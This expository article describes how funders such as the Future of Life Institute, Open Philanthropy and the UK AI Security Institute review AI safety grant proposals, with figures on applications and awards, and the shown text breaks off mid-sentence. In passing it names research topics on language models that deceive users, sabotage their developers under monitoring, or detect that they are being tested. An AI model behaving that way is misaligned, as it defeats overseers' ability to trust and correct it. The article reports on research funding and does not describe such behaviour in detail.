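# Peer review of research proposals on beneficial AI

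## What reviewers of AI safety proposals are asked to decide

A grant proposal is a written request for research funding. It sets out the question, method, people, timetable and cost. Funders usually receive more proposals than they can pay for, so they ask experts in the relevant fields to help them choose. This is called peer review, and the large public agencies that fund medicine and general science depend on it.

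Since 2015 a smaller group of funders has applied versions of the same procedure to research on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe and beneficial. They include the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit; Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025; and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

### What "beneficial AI" and "AI safety" cover

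"Beneficial AI" is a wider term than "AI safety". The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the call for proposals for an early grant competition in this field, limited funding to work on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" and excluded work aimed at making AI more capable. "Robust" meant that people can count on the benefits because the systems do what their users want. The example questions came from several fields: how people can keep meaningful control over an AI system once it has started to operate (computer science), how the law should handle liability for autonomous systems (law), and how a society with little employment could flourish (economics).

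"AI safety" is narrower and covers research on preventing serious harm from AI, whether people misuse a system or the system acts against its makers' intentions. Much of this research is called alignment, which UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project in 2025 and narrowed its scope to two questions, listed in *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

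A funder's choice of where to draw this boundary largely determines what a reviewer should count as important. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, excluded work that wasn't likely to be highly relevant to global catastrophes caused by AI, so it would probably have ruled out the 2015 question about a society with little employment. Economists can still compete under the narrower definition. One of AISI's grants went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues, who are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

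### From call to award

The Alignment Project is a convenient case to follow, because AISI published its timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* and its numbers afterwards.

A funder first publishes a call, an invitation to submit proposals that gives the scope, rules and criteria. AISI opened its call on 30 July 2025 and set a deadline six weeks later. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, a short application that a funder uses to decide who may submit a full one. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety set a limit of 300 words for this stage. The short form saves a good deal of labour. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). When success rates are low, most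 of those hours go into proposals that are not funded.

AISI first checked eligibility, then judged each expression of interest on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" (whether the results could inform policy or help make systems safer) and how likely the team was to deliver with the resources it requested. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and invited 101 of the applications to the next stage.

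There the applicants had four weeks to write full proposals, each with a research plan and a budget. AISI assigned each applicant a "research sponsor" to help.

External reviewers are experts who score proposals alone and in writing and take no part in the decision meeting. A panel is a group of experts that meets to discuss, score or rank a set of proposals, often with the external reviews available. The Swiss National Science Foundation, for example, collects at least two external reports on each project proposal before its panel makes a recommendation (Müller, Okasa and colleagues, 2026, *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*). At AISI, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and the rules excluded the sponsors from the final assessment.

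Panels commonly rank proposals. The Future of Life Institute planned for a panel of scientists to produce a final ranking of the full proposals, which would determine the winners. The cut-off line is the point in such a ranking where the money runs out. Some funders build the ranking from scores. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's agency for medical research, each eligible panel member scores a discussed proposal from 1 (best) to 9. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* explains that the final score is the mean of these scores multiplied by ten, so it ranges from 10 to 90. Proposals that the panel considers too weak to discuss get no final score.

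The funder usually makes the final decision on awards. At NIH, an advisory council carries out a second review, considering how the research fits the priorities of the institute that would fund it. At NSF, a programme officer, the staff member who runs the review, recommends an award or a rejection to a division director. UK AISI announced 60 awards from its first round. This was under 8% of applications but well over half of the full proposals, so most applicants were rejected on the short first form. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

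Some funders skip steps in the review process. Coefficient Giving used its own staff instead of a panel. An investigator worked through each promising proposal with the applicant and sometimes consulted outside advisers. NSF has moved some way in this direction. The Consortium of Social Science Associations, an American advocacy group, reports in *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* that NSF rules in force since 15 December 2025 lowered the minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and made panels optional. The changes were meant to give programme officers more flexibility and speed up awards, according to the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process*.

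### How reviewing a proposal differs from reviewing a paper

Grant reviewers judge research that has not been done yet. Suppose a team is working on a method for detecting when a language model is deceiving its user. A journal reviewer can look at the finished experiments and see how often the method worked. A grant reviewer has only the plan, and must forecast whether the method will work and what anyone would learn if it did not. Müller and colleagues identify this forecasting, along with the focus on feasibility, as a main difference between the two kinds of review.

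Grant reviewers also have to judge the applicants and the budget. Applicants, unlike researchers submitting a finished paper, have not yet shown that they can do the work. Funders treat budgets differently. AISI considered the budget alongside the team, while NIH asks reviewers whether the budget is reasonable but tells them to keep the answer out of the score.

Grant review typically has one round, whereas journal reviewers help to improve a paper over several. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes the main purpose of grant review as filtering out the worst applications and selecting the most promising. NIH's guide (2025) tells reviewers to evaluate an application as it stands and not to redesign it. The AI safety funders have been less strict. AISI's sponsors helped to shape the full proposals, and Open Philanthropy told some applicants to revise their expressions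 of interest and resubmit them. This help probably makes projects better, but it also makes it harder for a reviewer to tell how much of a good plan is the applicant's own.

Finally, proposals compete for a fixed sum, so a reviewer can find nothing wrong with a proposal and still see it rejected if the money goes to better ones. Mistakes also have different consequences than in journal review. Müller and colleagues repeat the psychiatrist Simon Wessely's observation that journal articles report completed research, while a rejected proposal is often a study that nobody will ever do.

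### Four judgements inside one score

Reviewers typically finish with a single number or recommendation. It combines their answers to four questions:

- Is the work sound? If the team did exactly what it proposes, would the method answer the question?
- Would success matter?
- Will this team succeed?
- Would the work happen without the grant?

A proposal can do well on one of these four questions and badly on another. For example, a well-designed experiment may produce a result that no one needs, or applicants may lack the skills to carry out an important project. Funders' criteria cover some of the questions more fully than others.

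| | NIH | Future of Life Institute | UK AISI | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the work sound? | Rigour and feasibility | Scientific rigour; feasibility in the time available | Feasibility | Fit between activities and theory of change; project risks |
| Would success matter? | Importance of the research | Importance if successful; new lines of inquiry | Relevance, innovation, actionability | Plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk |
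| Will this team succeed? | Expertise and resources | Qualifications of the team | Team and requested resources | Track record; strategic judgement |
| Would it happen anyway? | No criterion | Priority for work that lacks other funding | No criterion | Not on its list, which is non-exhaustive |

(A theory of change is the stated chain of steps by which a project's results would lead to the intended benefit.)

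NIH has gone furthest in separating the questions. Under its *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which applies to most of its research project grants with due dates from 25 January 2025, reviewers give one score for importance and another for rigour and feasibility. They say whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient but do not score them, a change NIH made to limit the influence of general scientific reputation. NIH also forbids reviewers to average the two scores. The importance score limits the overall score, on the reasoning that good methods cannot make a minor project matter more. A proposal with a 6 for importance and a 1 for rigour would average 3.5 on a scale where 1 is best, but under the NIH rule its overall score can be no better than 6.

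That scheme omits the question of counterfactual value, which is what a grant achieves beyond what would have happened anyway. The Future of Life Institute put this question near the centre of its 2015 call. It wanted to fund research that "would otherwise go unperformed" because it was long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream, and it expected that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for NSF or a corporate laboratory.

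A simple formula relates the four judgements to each other:

value added by the grant ≈ *p* × *v* × (1 − *q*)

Here *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, which depends on both the soundness of the work and the ability of the team, *v* is the value of success, and *q* is the chance that the same work would go ahead without the grant. The first part of the formula closely matches the wording of one of the institute's criteria, a high product of likelihood of success and importance if successful. Dividing the result by the cost gives something close to the "expected positive impact per dollar" that the institute planned to use to rate proposals.

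An invented example shows how much *q* can affect the choice between proposals. Two projects would each be worth 100 units if they succeeded. The first has a 60% chance of success, but there is a 90% chance that a company would do the same work anyway, so the grant adds 60 × 0.1, or 6 units. The second has a 20% chance of success and a 10% chance of going ahead without the grant, so the grant adds 20 × 0.9, or 18 units. A reviewer who considered only soundness, importance and the team would choose the first project, where the grant adds less. In practice *q* is hard to estimate, particularly for an external reviewer who reads a few proposals and does not know who else might pay. The funder's staff are probably better placed to estimate it. The Future of Life Institute required full proposals to list all the senior researchers' current and pending funding, which gives at least some evidence.

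Reviewers may not judge questions separately even when the form lists them separately. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024), 605 experienced reviewers scored short summaries of mock NIH proposals. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described a risky method, a risky lead researcher or both. On a scale where lower is better, the average score for the significance of the research was 1.94 when only the researcher was risky and 2.41 when the method was risky too, although a weak method does not make a question less significant. In every version, the score for the method tracked the overall score more closely than any other criterion did. This suggests that doubts about a method can affect how reviewers judge the significance of the research, though the shift was only about half a point and the participants read summaries, not whole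 proposals.

Reviewers also disagree about how much each question should count. In interviews for *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, one reviewer considered feasibility less important than originality, and a few others thought that a funder should not reject a proposal for its method alone, since reviewers can suggest improvements. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* uses the term "commensuration bias" for cases where two reviewers rate a proposal the same on every criterion but give different overall scores because they weight the criteria differently. *Criteria for assessing grant applications*, a systematic review by Hug and Aeschbach (2020), found that some of the criteria reviewers use conflict with the ideal of impartiality. Most of its evidence comes from medicine and health, and it called for studies in other fields. None of these findings comes from AI safety, but they probably apply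 to its reviewers too.

### What makes the task harder in AI safety

Reviewers of AI safety proposals have less to judge by than most reviewers because the field has no agreed measure of success. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that the benefits of curiosity-driven science are hard to measure because they arrive late and unpredictably. Measuring benefits is surely at least as hard for research meant to prevent disasters that might not have happened anyway.

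Few people know AI safety well enough to judge a proposal, and many of those who do are applicants or colleagues of applicants. Limited expertise can also shape a call for proposals before anyone applies. Open Philanthropy, for example, acknowledged that its list of 21 research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew.

The value of the research also often depends on AI systems that nobody has built yet. Open Philanthropy thought that many of the techniques that might make early transformative AI safe would probably stop working once AI became capable enough. A reviewer can therefore be confident that an experiment will work on today's models but have little idea whether the result will hold for the later systems that are the reason for funding it.

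## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited researchers to propose ways of keeping AI safe and beneficial, and reviewers judged the proposals. Open Philanthropy, which paid for part of the competition, considered it the first formal request for proposals in the field. Both organisations wrote about the competition at some length, so readers can trace the money from the donor to the projects and see where the process had problems.

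### The gift and the call

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended, and the meeting led to a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, an open letter on beneficial AI and a document setting out research priorities. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2015) announced on 15 January that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to work involving fields such as economics, law and policy.

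The same month, the institute invited proposals for the first $6 million. It offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and up to $1.5 million to set up a research centre on AI policy. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, carried the news. *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members had long been interested in AI risk, encouraged them to apply. The institute was therefore recruiting both established academics, most of whom had not worked on AI safety, and a smaller group who had been thinking about it for years.

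The Future of Life Institute required proposals to be "topical" and "impactful". A topical proposal aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. The institute gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its 2015 abilities. Such research could study advanced AI directly or address a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step. Much ordinary computer science, such as proving that a program has no bugs, could plausibly count as a first step.

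For the impact test, the institute listed eight factors that reviewers should consider, among others, in estimating the good a proposal would do per dollar:

1. intellectual merit, rigour and originality
2. the likelihood of success multiplied by the importance of success
3. the likelihood of opening up new lines of research
4. feasibility in the time available
5. the team's qualifications for the topic
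6. the part the grant might play in someone's career
7. cost effectiveness, meaning scientific return per dollar and not per proposal
8. the potential to reach other researchers and the public

The institute gave these factors no weights, which left room for commensuration bias. Some factors also overlap. A reviewer who doubts that a project will work may mark it down for likelihood of success, again for feasibility and perhaps a third time for the team. This would heavily penalize the risky projects that the second factor was supposed to let in.

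The institute expected to spend about 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, though it planned to adjust these shares based on the number and quality of the applications.

Anyone could lead a project, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015). A lack of academic credentials or publications would not disqualify applicants, although reviewers would take qualifications into account. On the same page, the institute described repackaging one's usual work to fit the theme as "fishing for money" and said it would neither fund such proposals nor renew any it had funded by mistake.

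### From 300 applications to 37 grants

Initial proposals were due on 1 March. Each included a short budget, the lead researcher's CV and a summary of 300 to 500 words for project grants or 500 to 1,000 words for centre grants. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, reported on 30 March in *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) that the institute had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. The institute invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals.

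The first-round reviewers were mostly professors of AI, law and economics, with some experts from industry. The institute kept their names confidential. It reported 16 grant reviewers in its annual report but did not say how they divided the work. If all 16 took part in the first round and two of them read each application, they would have averaged nearly 40 applications apiece in about a month.

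Full proposals were due on 17 May. Applicants could write up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, and also submitted a detailed budget and the names of three possible referees. The review panel met in late June, and the institute announced the winners on 1 July, less than six months after Musk's gift.

Of the 37 winners, 32 received project grants, four received grants for conferences or education, and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University received $1.5 million for a policy research centre. About one in eight applicants won a grant, as did about half of those invited to write a full proposal. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the total at about $7 million. The institute's annual report gives $7.1 million, but the grants it lists add up to about $6.7 million.

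The panel had to rank a wide variety of proposals, as the Future of Life Institute's summary of the winning projects in *$11M AI safety research program launched* shows. Alex Aiken of Stanford proposed to build software that comes with a formal proof that its reasoning obeys the laws of probability. Peter Asaro of the New School proposed a book on who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Paul Christiano, at Berkeley, wanted to design AI systems guided by what a human operator would have done if involved.

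The policy centre received about 22% of the money on the published list, close to the 20% the institute had expected to spend on policy. Conferences and education received about 7%, less than half the expected share.

### A second funder and the pressure on budgets

Open Philanthropy published two accounts of its part in the competition. The first appeared in August 2015, and its fullest surviving version is GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was one of the two organisations that created Open Philanthropy. The second account, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), was written when the projects had been running for about a year and a half.

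Howie Lempel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised the organisation and later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that the institute would have to reject a number of promising proposals if it had only $6 million. In about May, Open Philanthropy told the institute that it planned to add at least $1 million. Its representatives then attended the June panel meeting and focused on the proposals whose funding depended on the extra money. They settled on $1,186,000, which Open Philanthropy judged enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest.

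The extra money also solved a problem with the terms of Musk's gift, which the institute had to spend evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project would draw only on the first year's $2 million, so funding many short projects would use up the first year's money and leave some of the third year's unspent. Lempel helped to restructure the budgets of about ten grants, in some cases by spreading a shorter project over more years, and Open Philanthropy's money covered others that could not be spread. Without these measures, some good short projects would probably have lost out to longer ones for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

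Having two funders created a difficulty. Before choosing how many applicants to invite, the institute asked Open Philanthropy roughly how much it might give, and estimated from a poll of the reviewers how many proposals were high-quality. Open Philanthropy's staff liked the proposals overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. They attributed this to the institute's double role, which gave it reason to point out weaknesses as a partner but to play them down as a fundraiser.

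The size of the grants was a more serious problem. The first-round reviewers had seen more good applications than the institute could fund, and the institute emailed the finalists to say that the panel would have an incentive to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. In the email, which GiveWell reproduces, the institute predicted that requests for $250,000 would have a much higher success rate than requests for $500,000, and that requests for $100,000 would have a significantly higher rate still. It urged applicants to do whatever they could to cut their budgets.

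The grants look small. The median project grant, calculated from the published list, was about $130,000. Ten of the 32 were under $100,000, the lower end of the range in the call for proposals, and the largest was $342,727. One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to Grace's project, AI Impacts, which studies the likely course and consequences of advanced AI. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected the grant to pay for roughly one part-time researcher for a year. Open Philanthropy was surprised in 2017 that many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

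There was a reasonable case for small grants. Nobody knew in 2015 which lines of research would matter, and Open Philanthropy wanted the competition to support a wide range of approaches. The institute also capped overhead, the share of a grant that a university takes for its general costs, at 15%. It argued that $250,000 from the institute should therefore pay for as much research as a significantly larger federal grant.

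Even a small grant required a long proposal, and researchers with other sources of money had less reason to write one. Several applicants who were considering withdrawing raised this concern with Open Philanthropy. They stayed in, but some others, with what it considered strong proposals from leading institutions, withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy thought that pressure on budgets may have contributed to these withdrawals, and that it may partly explain why deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI systems, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It never discussed the reasons with the people who had left, so the link is a guess. If the guess is right, pressure on budgets helped drive away some strong applicants before the panel met, which better reviewing could not have prevented.

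### What one reviewer changed

Amodei also joined the institute's review panel. In the first round, he argued for advancing 11 proposals, and 10 advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that these 10 would have been rejected without him. Four of them eventually won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn.

Open Philanthropy took the four successes as a sign that Amodei's presence was probably beneficial. About half of the other finalists won grants, so the proposals that the other reviewers would apparently have rejected in the first round did nearly as well as the ones they had chosen. This suggests that the screening was turning away proposals about as good as some of those it let through, and there may have been more that had no one to argue for them. However, ten proposals are a small sample, and Amodei also took part in the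 panel's meetings, so he may have helped the same proposals a second time.

About eight of the 37 winning proposals were below the cut-off line when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant. Open Philanthropy later read the first-year reports of these eight projects and judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It did not publish the same count for the other winners, so it is impossible to tell whether the panel's ranking predicted how well projects would go. Some of the eight might also have been funded without Open Philanthropy's money, if the institute had cut the other grants.

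### The 2017 assessment

Open Philanthropy regarded the competition mainly as a way to help a new field grow, which made success hard to measure. Its 2017 assessment sorted many of the projects into groups:

- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine more were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have paid for them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition.
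- Six were about policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy probably would not have wanted to fund these, and thought it somewhat likely that at least some would have gone ahead anyway.
- Eight went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. These people, too, would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects with or without the grants.

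It also thought that two grants for training in reasoning skills, one of them for a summer programme, were likely to be valuable.

Open Philanthropy singled out 13 of the 37 grants, about a third, as especially useful or promising. That could be a good result for speculative research in a field that barely existed, but there is no similar programme from the time to compare it with. The doubts about the policy grants may show that the panel was worse at judging policy than computer science, or only that the two funders wanted different things from policy research.

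According to the assessment, Open Philanthropy had also become somewhat more worried about relabelling, where a proposal nominally addresses AI safety but continues work that the researchers would have done anyway. Such a project has a *q* close to 1 in the formula from the previous section.

The institute's rule against "fishing for money" shows that it expected some applicants to relabel their existing research. The institute also required every full proposal to explain how the project fitted into the applicant's present research. The rule against fishing is hard to apply because similar past work is the best evidence that a team can carry out a project, but a relabelled project also follows similar past work. A computer scientist who has spent ten years on software verification and now proposes to verify AI systems may have found a new use for rare skills or may only have changed the title,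 and a reviewer who sees the proposal once often can't tell which.

The institute had a second chance to catch such cases, since it planned to review each project's progress every year and then stop, cut, continue or increase its funding. But this meant funding multi-year projects through a series of one-year grants. Grantees' feedback suggested to Open Philanthropy that committing the money for the whole period would make it easier for them to plan research and hire people.

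The institute reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought the competition had prompted AI researchers in neighbouring areas to consider safety and had made the subject more respectable. It was unsure how large these effects were, and thought its own money had probably added little to them because the competition would have gone ahead without it. Lempel believed taking part had been worth the money, but was less confident that it had been worth his time.

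These judgements need some caution because Open Philanthropy was assessing a programme it had helped to fund and run, and the institute's staff reviewed both accounts before publication. The 2017 assessment rests largely on the impressions of Lempel and of Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute to administer the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy. They had not studied the projects in depth and stated low confidence in their sorting of them. To protect reputations, they left most of the projects unnamed, so readers cannot check the sorting. GiveWell's version of the 2015 account disclosed friendships and past jobs that linked the funders' staff to several applicants. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute general support every year from 2017 to 2020. These ties and the institute's review would tend to make the accounts kinder, so their criticisms are probably more reliable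 than their praise.

Outside views of the competition are scarce. Several winners commented in public and were pleased. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova, told the Future of Life Institute that the programme filled a gap in international funding because of its emphasis on safety and mix of disciplines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on long-term AI safety for years, won two grants totalling $299,310, according to its *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), and planned to collaborate on two more. Open Philanthropy made applicants' complaints public. Some applicants had not understood which research was eligible, or whether they were supposed to negotiate the limit on overhead with their universities. Some were also concerned about who sat on the panel. The rejected proposals remain confidential, so outsiders cannot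 compare them with the winners.

### The narrower round of 2018

The institute ran a second competition with another $2 million from Musk's gift. Other funders had entered the field by then, but the institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) argued that many of them focused on immediate or fairly short-term issues. The institute therefore limited the new call to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform humans on all cognitive tasks or can learn to do so.

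| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Robust and beneficial AI | Safe and beneficial AGI |
| Planned size of project grants | $100,000 to $500,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Centre grants | Yes, on AI policy | No |
| Expected share for computer science | About 50% | About 70%, including related technical fields |
| Applications | About 300 | 181 |
| Amount requested | About $100 million | $47 million |
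| Grants awarded | 37 | 10 |
| Amount awarded | About $7 million | $2 million |
| Median project grant (by arithmetic) | About $130,000 | About $222,000 |

In 2018 the institute kept the two-stage procedure and most of the criteria, and the main change was a stricter test of relevance. In 2015 a near-term project needed only to be a likely first step towards solving long-term problems, but applicants now had to explain why their work was a *necessary* stepping stone towards safe AGI. If reviewers enforced this, it should have been harder to relabel other research as safety work. The institute also asked technical AI safety researchers to suggest topics and published the list with the call. The list gave newcomers a clearer idea of what research was wanted and may have reduced the confusion over eligibility, but it also gave people already in the field more influence over what others would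 propose.

About one application in 18 won a grant, compared with one in eight in 2015, but the individual grants were larger. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists grants ranging from $78,289 to $276,000. Two of the ten lead researchers, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Owain Evans of Oxford, had also won in 2015.

In 2018 the institute added a ninth impact factor, engaging appropriate communities, and gave collaborators outside North America and Europe as an example. Nine of the ten grants nevertheless went to lead researchers at American or British universities, and the tenth went to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University.

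## Writing the call and screening the first applications

Selection starts with the call, because researchers use it to decide whether to apply and how to present their work. The funder must choose how broad to make the scope, whether to list topics, how much information to request at first and which criteria to publish. Open Philanthropy and AISI made these choices quite differently in 2025.

### Listed topics or open questions

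Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 areas of technical research and offered about $40 million over five months. Open Philanthropy starred the eight areas it was most eager to fund and put a dagger beside three for which proposals would have to meet a high bar. Most of the starred areas involved experiments on existing language models, such as testing whether a monitoring system would catch a model that tried to sabotage its developers. The three areas with daggers were more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people.

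A list like this lets researchers see quickly whether their work fits, and it gives staff definite criteria for screening. But the funder then mostly receives the kinds of proposal it already had in mind. Open Philanthropy's list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, and it planned to give listed areas priority over unlisted ones. The high bar for new approaches also fits awkwardly with another part of the call, where Open Philanthropy asked for techniques that would still work on AI well beyond human level and doubted that any existing technique would. It may have expected to receive many weak proposals in that area and to have trouble telling them from the good ones.

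The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the Alignment Project around two broad questions about dangerous AI actions and arranged the suggested topics by discipline, so that an economist could go straight to the economics. It warned applicants not to treat the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of its importance, and welcomed proposals on problems it had not listed. Non-technical projects were also eligible, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a long set of answers for applicants. Some applicants to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition had not understood which research was eligible, and publishing answers like these should reduce that problem.

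| | Open Philanthropy | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 21 listed areas, some favoured | Two questions, with suggested topics by discipline |
| First application | 300 words | Up to 1,200 words in three parts, plus a career profile and five past outputs |
| Review | Rolling, until 15 April 2025 | After a single deadline, 10 September 2025 |
| Planned first reply | Within two weeks of applying | One week after the deadline |
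| Planned decision | About two months after applying | Eight to ten weeks after the deadline |
| Usual grant | $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £1 million |

A narrow scope does not guarantee relevant applications. The Corrigibility Research Fund is a small fund for work on corrigibility, roughly an AI system's disposition to help people correct it. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026), its sole manager describes reading more than 100 applications and judging about 75% not promising. Many applicants misunderstood the subject, and many proposals were similar to each other. Almost nobody proposed the philosophical or mathematical work that the manager wanted to fund.

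### What the first form can show

In 300 words, an applicant can state a problem and an approach but has little room to describe a method. Open Philanthropy didn't need much more, because it used the form only to decide which applicants to consider further. It expected to decide on small grants after requesting more information and holding a short video call, and to discuss larger ones at more length. It also wanted to gauge demand for funding, so it encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant.

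*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, allowed applicants 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applicants had to explain the importance of the problem, their method and its novelty in the first 500 words. The form therefore gave as much space to deliverables and timetable as to the research idea, which probably suited teams with a well-defined project better than those with an early idea.

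Some funders keep the first application short. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis Foundation's call for AI policy work, offers about $10 million in funding. The foundation estimates that the first application will take under an hour for someone who already has a project in mind.

AISI published notes on its five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and team and resources. It wanted plans that considered risks, work that went beyond small improvements to existing research, and tangible outputs that could reach people able to use them.

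Applications had to pass all five criteria, which can disadvantage unusual proposals. If the five judgements were independent, a proposal with an 80% chance of passing each criterion would have about a 33% chance of passing them all (0.8⁵). In practice the judgements overlap, so the chance would be higher. The AI Security Institute told applicants that it would assess first applications "holistically". It's unclear how strictly reviewers applied the requirement to pass all five.

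Published criteria help honest applicants, but they also help people who want to imitate what the funder likes. The manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund had written at length about corrigibility and became suspicious of applications that cited this writing superficially, often apparently with help from a language model. The manager still thought it worth publishing the fund's methods for transparency. Criteria based on particular evidence are harder to satisfy by imitation than criteria based on an attitude, such as concern about AI risk.

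### The Alignment Project from deadline to decision

AISI planned the rest of the process as follows:

1. **10 September 2025:** Applications close. Staff check that applicants are eligible and carry out due diligence, which includes looking at their legal registration and finances.
2. **By 17 September:** Research sponsors, the experts who will later help the shortlisted applicants, review the eligible applications against the five criteria. AISI tells applicants the outcome.
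3. **17 September to 15 October:** Each shortlisted applicant works with a sponsor on the full proposal. The sponsor can advise on scope, methods, risks and budget, and checks the proposal before the applicant submits it.
4. **15 October to 19 November:** A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the full proposals and makes recommendations. Partner funders may also score them on their own criteria. A selection board then decides.

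One week was very short for the first review. If two people had each spent 15 minutes on each of 800 applications, the reading would have taken 400 hours, or a full working week for ten people. AISI could have started on early applications before the deadline, and the eligibility check would have removed some. AISI does not appear to have published how many people read each application or how long they took.

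AISI had reasons to screen applications quickly. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), which announced an earlier programme, promised first-stage results within 12 weeks. The institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports that potential applicants asked for a clearer and faster process, and a later timetable in its *Grants* allowed only two to four weeks. The Alignment Project cut this to one week and attracted many more applications than the Challenge Fund, which had received somewhat over a hundred in its first three months.

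AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". This was sensible, because someone who has spent four weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to win. But the sponsors also reviewed the first applications. A sponsor who preferred proposals close to their own interests could have affected the shortlist, and the independent panel could not have reconsidered the proposals left out. AISI did say that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards.

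### The results and the missing second round

AISI shortlisted 101 of the more than 800 applications and funded 60. The UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned date for decisions. The winners came from eight countries, according to the announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

AISI may have told the winners earlier. The ELLIS Institute (2026), an AI research institute in Tübingen, announced on 10 February that three of its researchers had won funding to study whether AI models can detect that someone is testing them. At least one team therefore knew ten days before the government's announcement, but the published dates don't show whether AISI met its November target or whether applicants heard about the first stage within a week.

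In February, both AISI and the government said that the second round would open in the summer of 2026. AISI now says on its website that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grant programmes. It gives no reason there, but the money may have run out. The February announcements described £27 million as the total available for alignment research, and AISI now says that the first round awarded over £27 million. If the later figure is right, the first round used up the fund.

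The change matters most to the people AISI rejected. AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback but told them they could revise their proposals and reapply in future rounds. Without a second round, they have no explanation for the rejection and no obvious place to resubmit.

### Most of the selection happened at the first stage

The first stage removed about 87% of the applications:

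1 − 101/800 ≈ 0.87

At the second stage, 60 of the 101 remaining applicants (59%) won grants. AISI rejected roughly 740 applications altogether, about 700 of them (95%) on the basis of the short form. The first stage accounted for a smaller share of rejections in the 2015 competition, which invited about a quarter of applicants to write full proposals and funded about half of those.

The high success rate at the second stage was partly deliberate. AISI had no quota for the shortlist and planned to choose applications likely to win funding. The sponsors then helped to strengthen these applications.

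The fund also grew from £15 million to £27 million between the call and the announcement. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the increase and said its money would affect only how many vetted projects AISI could support, not how it chose them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. If the 60 grants came to £27 million, they averaged £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist, making the second stage much more selective.

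### What a short form saves and what it misses

Applicants save a lot of time when a funder rejects them early. Suppose a full proposal takes 116 hours, like the average one to the National Science Foundation, and the short form takes 10 hours, which is a guess. If all 800 applicants wrote full proposals, they would spend 92,800 hours. Under the two-stage process they would spend:

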